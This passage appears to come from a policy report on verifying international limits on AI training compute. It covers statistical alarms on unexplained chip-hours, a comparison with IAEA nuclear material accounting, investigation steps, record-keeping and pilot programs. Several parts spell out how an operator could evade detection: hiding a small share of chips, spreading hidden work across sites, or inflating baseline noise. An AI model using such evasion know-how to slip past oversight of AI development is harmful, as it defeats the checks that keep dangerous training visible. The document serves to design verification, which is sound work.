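The concealed run would be far smaller than a frontier run, but large enough to train a capable model from scratch. An operator might get more from the same compute by continuing to train a model it already had. Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining but say that international rules may eventually have to cover later training and the use of finished models. For such rules, comparing the concealed compute with complete training runs would understate what an operator could do with it.

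Monthly tests would probably detect a 5 percent excess if the residual had a standard deviation of 1 percent. The following table gives the chance of at least one alarm in three tests, assuming independent, normal errors and a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

| Hidden share of 100,000 chips | Operations in 90 days | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 3% |
| 0.5% | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 10% |
| 1% | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 25% |
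| 2% | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 75% |
| 5% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Over 99% |

An operator could therefore have a 75 percent chance of avoiding an alarm while doing almost as much computing as Beam's pretraining needed. The 5 percent case is mainly a danger if the verifier has no statistical baseline and tolerates any residual up to a fixed percentage.

An operator could spread hidden work across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could let several groups of around 5,000 chips jointly carry out a large run. Smaller groups could do the same on a smaller scale. An operator that hid 1 percent of each of five 100,000-chip clusters would have 5,000 chips in total. Separate tests of the five sites would have a 38 percent chance of raising at least one alarm each month. A single test of their combined residual, with the same overall false-alarm rate, would have a 72 percent chance. The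 verifier should therefore test each operator's total as well as its individual sites, although a systematic error common to all the sites would weaken the combined test.

### How nuclear accounting compares

Nuclear inspectors have worked with a similar residual for decades. For each accounting period, they calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

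With perfect measurements and no losses, material unaccounted for (MUF) would be zero. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* (2019) explains that the operator measures and records its material, and the agency checks those records through statistical sampling and its own measurements. Smaller measurement errors make the check more sensitive but can be expensive or difficult to achieve. Burr and colleagues say that an alarm typically occurs when MUF exceeds two to three times its standard error, which is the standard deviation expected from measurement error alone.

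The IAEA compares possible losses with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. Detecting a loss of 8 kilograms with 5 percent false alarms and 5 percent misses requires a standard error of at most 8 ÷ 3.3, or 2.4 kilograms.

The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan is far too large for that. Its planned throughput was 800 tonnes of heavy metal, mostly uranium, a year, far more than any plant the IAEA had dealt with before (Ehinger and Johnson, *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, 2009). Lyman cites a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of MIT that, with one inventory a year, inspectors could reliably detect only losses of at least 246 kilograms of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. Miller assumed a measurement error of 1 percent, then the international standard. His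 figure implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year, so the standard error alone would be about 75 kilograms.

The figure of 246 kilograms should not be taken as Rokkasho's actual performance, because Lyman was a critic of the plutonium industry writing for a conference, and Miller's estimate predates the plant's operation. But the underlying problem is not in doubt. Burr and colleagues, one of whom worked at the IAEA, write that large plants typically cannot detect the loss of one significant quantity over a year with 95 percent probability.

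A large AI cluster may be easier to check in this respect than Rokkasho, where a significant quantity was about 0.1 percent of yearly throughput. On the 100,000-chip cluster, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take 3.2 percent of capacity for 90 days, and 10²⁶ would take 32 percent. To detect the smaller run with a 1 percent false-alarm rate and a 5 percent miss rate, the verifier would need a standard deviation of 0.8 percent for the three-month average, or 1.4 percent for each month if all the errors were random. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would require standard deviations a tenth as large, which might be impractical without excellent records.

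It is better to start with the amount of compute that matters and then work out the accuracy required. Lyman reports that the IAEA once adopted a relaxed goal based on what its measurements could detect, and later dropped it. A verifier that set its limit the same way could end up with a test that every site passed but that could not detect a violation.

The IAEA combines accounting with other checks. *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010) proposes monitoring a reactor's fuel by counting the antineutrinos the reactor emits. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, the test could detect the loss of 73 kilograms of plutonium in 90 days with 95 percent probability. That is about nine times the significant quantity the agency aims to detect, but the paper notes that the agency's other devices also miss this goal on their own, and that inspectors use them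 in combination.

Nuclear experience also shows that the standard error is hard to find. Ehinger and Johnson describe the lack of reliable error estimates from the operator of Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant as a major problem. Differences between the amount of plutonium that reactors were supposed to have shipped and the amount the plant received were also biased in ways specific to each type of reactor. Residuals might likewise differ systematically between types of AI chip, so a verifier should be cautious about applying one baseline to every type.

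The comparison with plutonium fails partly because compute is harder to measure after the fact. Inspectors can shut down a plant after the accounts close and measure the plutonium still inside. A chip-hour is gone once it has passed, and the model it helped train can be copied onto a few drives, so a verifier that didn't collect evidence at the time may have no way to repeat the measurement.

The significant quantity is also based on the physics of nuclear weapons, and the IAEA's goal was still 8 kilograms decades after the agency adopted it. An agreement on compute would have to revise its limit, and perhaps its alarm thresholds, as algorithms improve.

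Most of a nuclear plant's standard error comes from instruments, which inspectors can test against samples of known composition, while much of a cluster's residual comes from the operator's own habits, such as how it tests servers and which logs it keeps. A dishonest operator could deliberately make its residual erratic during the baseline period so that the verifier sets a higher threshold. An agreement could prevent this by capping the residual's standard deviation and requiring better records from any operator that exceeds the cap.

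## Investigate an excess and improve the records

When the residual exceeds the threshold, the verifier knows that an unusual amount of compute lacks an explanation, but not why. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If two pieces of data that should match do not, it may be because somebody tried to cheat, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software misjudged an unusual case. Unexplained chip-hours also have several possible causes, since secret training, a lost log file and a busy month of repairs all raise the residual.

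Uncertainty about whether an anomaly comes from technical error or malice weakens deterrence by giving cheaters an excuse, and it makes accusations risky. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. The agreed procedure for investigating alarms should therefore end by attributing each anomaly to error or malice. Cankaya does not specify the steps, and asks readers what the procedure could borrow from checks on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

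Better sensors only partly solve the problem. An alarm from Kimpson's current monitor means that a chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time while the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI, and its scores for those programs were no different from those for hidden training. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a whole facility and looked for the rhythm of training, in which chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results. They warn that processing requests in large batches, or running some programs unrelated to AI, could produce a similar rhythm.

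### Steps after an alarm

Baker and colleagues list five responses to an ambiguous finding, from the mildest to the most drastic: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a precautionary pause, and partial penalties.

Suppose the 16,384-chip cluster normally leaves 1.0 percent of a month's capacity unexplained, the threshold is 3.3 percent, and one month's residual is 4.3 percent. The excess over the average is about 390,000 chip-hours. The verifier would first ask the operator for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. Studies of arms control have found such commissions helpful. The operator might reply that staff spent a day testing all 2,048 servers for silent data corruption, which would account for 393,216 chip-hours.

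The verifier can start checking this against meter readings it already has. If only 1,500 servers were active outside recorded jobs for 24 hours, the search accounts for 288,000 chip-hours, and the operator still has to explain about 100,000. The operator should have to explain the whole excess over the average, because explaining less than a third of it would be enough to bring the residual back to the threshold.

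If the answer is unsatisfactory, the verifier can open a focused investigation, applying its usual methods more intensively to the servers, jobs or staff in question. It might repeat a larger sample of the declared work, or interview the technicians who ran the tests. Baker and colleagues compare this with the IAEA's practice of remeasuring a nuclear plant's whole inventory, which is slow and expensive. But a compute investigation has to rely on evidence saved at the time. The cost of an investigation gives operators a reason to keep good records.

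More intrusive checks would reveal information that the agreement normally protects. An automated compliance test might usually give the verifier only a yes or no. The two sides could allow longer answers, but even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm. They could also let people read the operator's declarations, starting with the operator's own employees. As a last resort, the verifier could read the code, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge would break confidentiality.

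In extreme cases the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost the operator of the example cluster about $790,000 a day. The shutdown would ensure that no violation was continuing on those chips, but would reveal little about how they had already been used.

The remaining option is to impose part of a penalty, or to impose it only with some probability, which is meant to deter operators from committing a serious violation through a series of ambiguous ones. Honest operators will also exceed the threshold occasionally, so it would be fairer to penalize repeated failures to explain an excess than the alarms themselves. Refusal to answer is a simpler case. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define it as a violation in its own right.

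If the operator rents its chips to customers, investigators also have to establish who was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers to report their customers' violations. A report would then point to the customer, while failure to report something the provider should have noticed could suggest that the provider was complicit.

### Evidence for each claimed cause

An honest explanation should fit evidence from several sources, preferably including some that the operator does not control.

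| Claimed cause | Records the operator should have | Evidence to compare with them |
|---|---|---|
| A chip or other part failed | Error code, failed health check, repair ticket | Serial numbers of the old and new parts, supplier's return records |
| A run restarted | End and start times of successive job records, staff logbook | A drop in power across all the run's chips, followed by a rise |
| A run repeated lost steps | Repeated step numbers in the training log | Checkpoint times, inferred from traffic to storage |
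| Staff tested repaired servers | Test logs with servers, times and results | Power traces that match the standard test, little traffic to other servers |
| Staff searched for silent data corruption | List of servers tested and their results | Meter readings from each server, interviews with technicians |
| New servers arrived | Acceptance test logs | Delivery papers, new serial numbers |
| An engineer debugged a program | Session label, command log | Short bursts of power on a few chips, an interview with the engineer |
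| A researcher abandoned an experiment | Job record, code and settings | A repeat of part of the experiment on trusted chips |
| A program repeated calculations to save memory | Recomputation settings | A repeat of several training steps, with a count of operations |

Checkpoint times are especially useful because saving a checkpoint leaves signs outside the training program. *From Detection to Recovery* identifies 523 checkpoints over 55 days from bursts of writing to storage, which coincided with brief drops in chip activity. For 23 training runs that ended abnormally, Lablup measured the time between the last burst and the end of the run. The runs lost an average of 0.98 hours each and 22.6 hours in total, or about 10,800 chip-hours on 480 chips. A verifier could estimate lost work this way and compare it with the repeated steps in the training log. Lablup took its readings from the training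 servers, so a verifier would also want counters from the storage system or a sensor on the storage network.

Timing can also link a failed job to a hardware fault. Kokolis and colleagues attributed a job's failure to a fault if a health check detected the fault in the job's last 10 minutes or in the 5 minutes after it ended. Meta had tuned the checks so that fewer than 1 percent of successful jobs coincided with a failed check, so a match is unlikely to be chance. But the operator's own software runs these checks, so the verifier should still ask which part staff repaired.

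A chip may need replacing even if it never reported an error code. Lablup replaced one chip because the server could no longer detect it. The chip had reported no error codes, but over about 55 days it had swapped 254 faulty rows of memory for spare ones, most within one week. A verifier that required an error code would have rejected this repair, even though the chip's memory counter was good evidence for it.

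Comparing a server with others doing the same work can also provide evidence. When a chip failed on one of the 60 servers in a Lablup training run, the number of running processes on that server fell to zero, and signals from its hardware to its main processor dropped by at least two thirds. Readings from the other servers showed no such change at that moment.

### Causes that remain unknown

Sometimes even the operator does not know what happened. Kokolis and colleagues could not attribute many of the hardware failures on Meta's research clusters to a cause. Some servers stopped responding without failing any other health check. They also could not reliably track restart and checkpoint overhead, so even an honest operator might be unable to account for the hours lost to failures and overhead.

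Symptoms can point to the wrong component. A healthy chip may report a communication timeout because another chip is still waiting for data. Kokolis and colleagues recommend collecting signals from the user's program, the system software and the hardware, and ruling out causes one at a time, as a doctor does in a differential diagnosis. A verifier could use the same method, but should not treat every missing signal as suspicious. For example, most PCIe failures on Meta's larger cluster had no matching error code from the chip.

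Records of the same period may also differ. Besides the 17 failure events and 21 server failures mentioned earlier, Lablup counted 14 periods of downtime and 23 training runs that ended abnormally. All four counts are correct, but they differ because one downtime can involve several servers and a run can end abnormally without a hardware fault. The verifier should match individual incidents by server and time, since comparing totals would produce meaningless discrepancies.

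Cankaya's requirement that every case end in a finding of error or malice therefore seems too strict. An agreement could instead let the operator close some cases as unexplained, as long as their chip-hours, added up from month to month, stay within a fixed limit. The limit should depend on how much compute a violation would need. Once an operator reached it, further unexplained cases would lead to closer inspection or a requirement to keep better records.

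### Records that lower the noise floor

Operators can prevent many investigations by recording more as events happen. In the central case estimated earlier, adding repair logs to a full set of job records reduced unexplained compute from about 1.0 to 0.2 percent of capacity.

A long training run may consist of hundreds of jobs. Kokolis and colleagues group them into a "job run", whose jobs may have different IDs. Lablup had to reconstruct its chains of automatic retries by looking for consecutive sessions with the same task name. It would be more reliable to give each run a permanent identifier and each attempt its own number, and never overwrite the record of an earlier attempt. If checkpoints, health checks and repair tickets carried the same identifier, the verifier could trace an interruption from the first error to the resumed run.

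**Declared test and maintenance windows.** Before a planned test, the operator can declare which servers it will test, which program it will run and for how long. Faults can occur at any time, so urgent tests would need a rule that allows notice shortly after a server leaves service. Software like Reflection's, which already takes unhealthy servers out of service, could send much of this notice automatically.

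Standard tests would also be easier to recognize from power readings. Kimpson's monitor could accept three kinds of declared work at once, but only if its baseline included recordings of all three. An operator that used the same acceptance test for every repaired server would need to record fewer patterns.

The operator could label each interactive session with its purpose, such as "debugging", "profiling" or "model evaluation", and the name of a responsible person. This would take seconds. Reflection already appoints an owner for each major training launch. The label is weak evidence, because the operator chooses it, but the verifier would know whom to ask. Labels would also make unusual sessions easier to find, such as one labeled "debugging" that keeps hundreds of chips at full power for a week.

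**Automatic goodput accounting.** Reflection kept tracing software on throughout Beam's training and used it to automate its goodput accounting, sorting the phases of the training loop into categories and adding up their durations. The software ran inside the training program, so it could not cover tests between jobs or on servers under repair. For a full account, the operator would have to combine the traces with scheduler and repair records by server and time, and count any active hours left over as the residual.

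Staff notes are still useful for events that software cannot interpret. Reflection kept two people on call throughout the run, in 24-hour shifts, and they logged times and remedies so that later shifts could look up earlier fixes. A verifier could compare these entries with the automatic records, especially for long outages.

### Cost and confidentiality

These records would take little storage space. Lablup collected about 750 kinds of measurement from 63 servers every 30 seconds, producing 126 GB in 55 days. At the same rate, 2,048 servers would produce about 2.2 TB a month, less than a third the size of one checkpoint from Beam's pretraining. Two power readings a second from every server, at 8 bytes each, would add about 85 GB a month. That rate was enough for Kimpson and colleagues to detect ordinary training in their simulations.

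Baker and colleagues estimate that storing even the data that models process would add only around 0.01 percent to the cost of running the models.

Meters, inspectors and trusted computers for repeating work would cost more. Cankaya expects that a verification system would have to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, to be politically and commercially acceptable. No one has yet built a complete system that could show whether these targets are realistic.

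Confidentiality is a more serious objection. Job records can reveal which projects a company considers important, and code and settings may be its most valuable secrets. In Cankaya's design, the operator keeps the data and gives the verifier only a hash, a short string that would no longer match if anyone changed the data. The verifier later picks random samples, and the operator loads them into an isolated system that runs the agreed checks and releases only the agreed result. Baker and colleagues suggest handling meters as the IAEA does, with inspectors reading device logs on site under the facility owner's supervision. The owner could also check a random sample of the verifier's devices for hidden functions.

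These measures protect operators reasonably well during routine checks, but less well once an investigation reaches the more intrusive steps. A hash shows only that a log has not changed since the operator submitted the hash, so the log could have been false from the start. The operator should therefore submit hashes daily or more often, before it knows which periods the verifier will question. The verifier still has to compare the logs with readings from its own meters.

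Operators may also object to keeping sensitive data for long. Baker and colleagues suggest storing it for perhaps days, especially where no discrepancies appear. This would be too short for logs that support a monthly reconciliation, since the operator might delete the evidence before the verifier calculated the residual. The operator could delete customers' prompts quickly but keep job times, server numbers and test results until that month's accounts were settled.

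### Pilot measurements and agreed baselines

Before any agreement exists, operators and governments could start measuring how much compute goes unexplained in honest clusters. Baker and colleagues propose pilot programs through voluntary commitments by companies or joint projects with government AI security institutes. The UK AI Security Institute has set a precedent for confidential testing by working with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, on a pilot of safety evaluations that protect both sides' information. Scher and Thiergart rate compute accounting as moderately feasible, on a timescale of less than a year.

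A useful pilot would place independent meters on several clusters of different ages and uses, and reconcile their records for at least several months with no penalties. It should report the average residual, its variation and its causes. To find the causes, staff could investigate a random sample of the active server-hours that have no record. The central case with complete job records but no repair logs has 114,000 unexplained chip-hours a month, or about 14,000 server-hours. Staff could sample 400 of these server-hours to estimate the share from any one cause to within about 5 percentage points. The estimate would be less accurate if many of the hours came from the same incident, so the pilot should also count incidents.

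The pilot should also test whether reconciliation can detect undeclared work. Staff could run a job of known size, leave it out of the records and check whether the residual rises by the right amount. Kimpson recommends similar tests for power monitors because a monitor that raises no alarms may be broken. With one faulty baseline, Kimpson's monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no false alarms on the declared work. Even a simple test would have exposed the fault, because the monitor flagged only 0.17 percent of readings from training that nobody had tried to hide, while the working version flagged 100 percent.

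Some material for shared power baselines is already public. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* provides power readings taken every 0.1 seconds from H100s during training, fine-tuning and serving. The workloads are mostly standard benchmarks that others can repeat. A cluster's baseline would also need recordings of idle chips, restarts and acceptance tests.

The verifier should witness those recordings and spread them over several days. A baseline that Kimpson built from about four minutes of one recording wrongly flagged 11 percent of the rest of that recording and 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. These results came from one chip and a small model. Kimpson did not test how much more recording a company with many models would need.

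Each facility may also need a list of harmless signals. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues found a regular fluctuation caused by the chip's power management. They compare it with the instrument noise that gravitational-wave researchers catalogue and exclude. The verifier would need access to the facility to compile such a list. A match with a listed signal should lower suspicion without automatically ending an inquiry, because a dishonest operator could exploit a fixed list of exceptions.

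Tests on single chips cannot replace a pilot on a working cluster. On a single A100, the regular rhythm of training changed power draw by only about 0.4 percent, because one chip does not have to stop and exchange results with others. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated data for the whole facility, partly because real measurements at that scale are proprietary. They plan to measure training on many chips with an external meter, but do not yet have the hardware.
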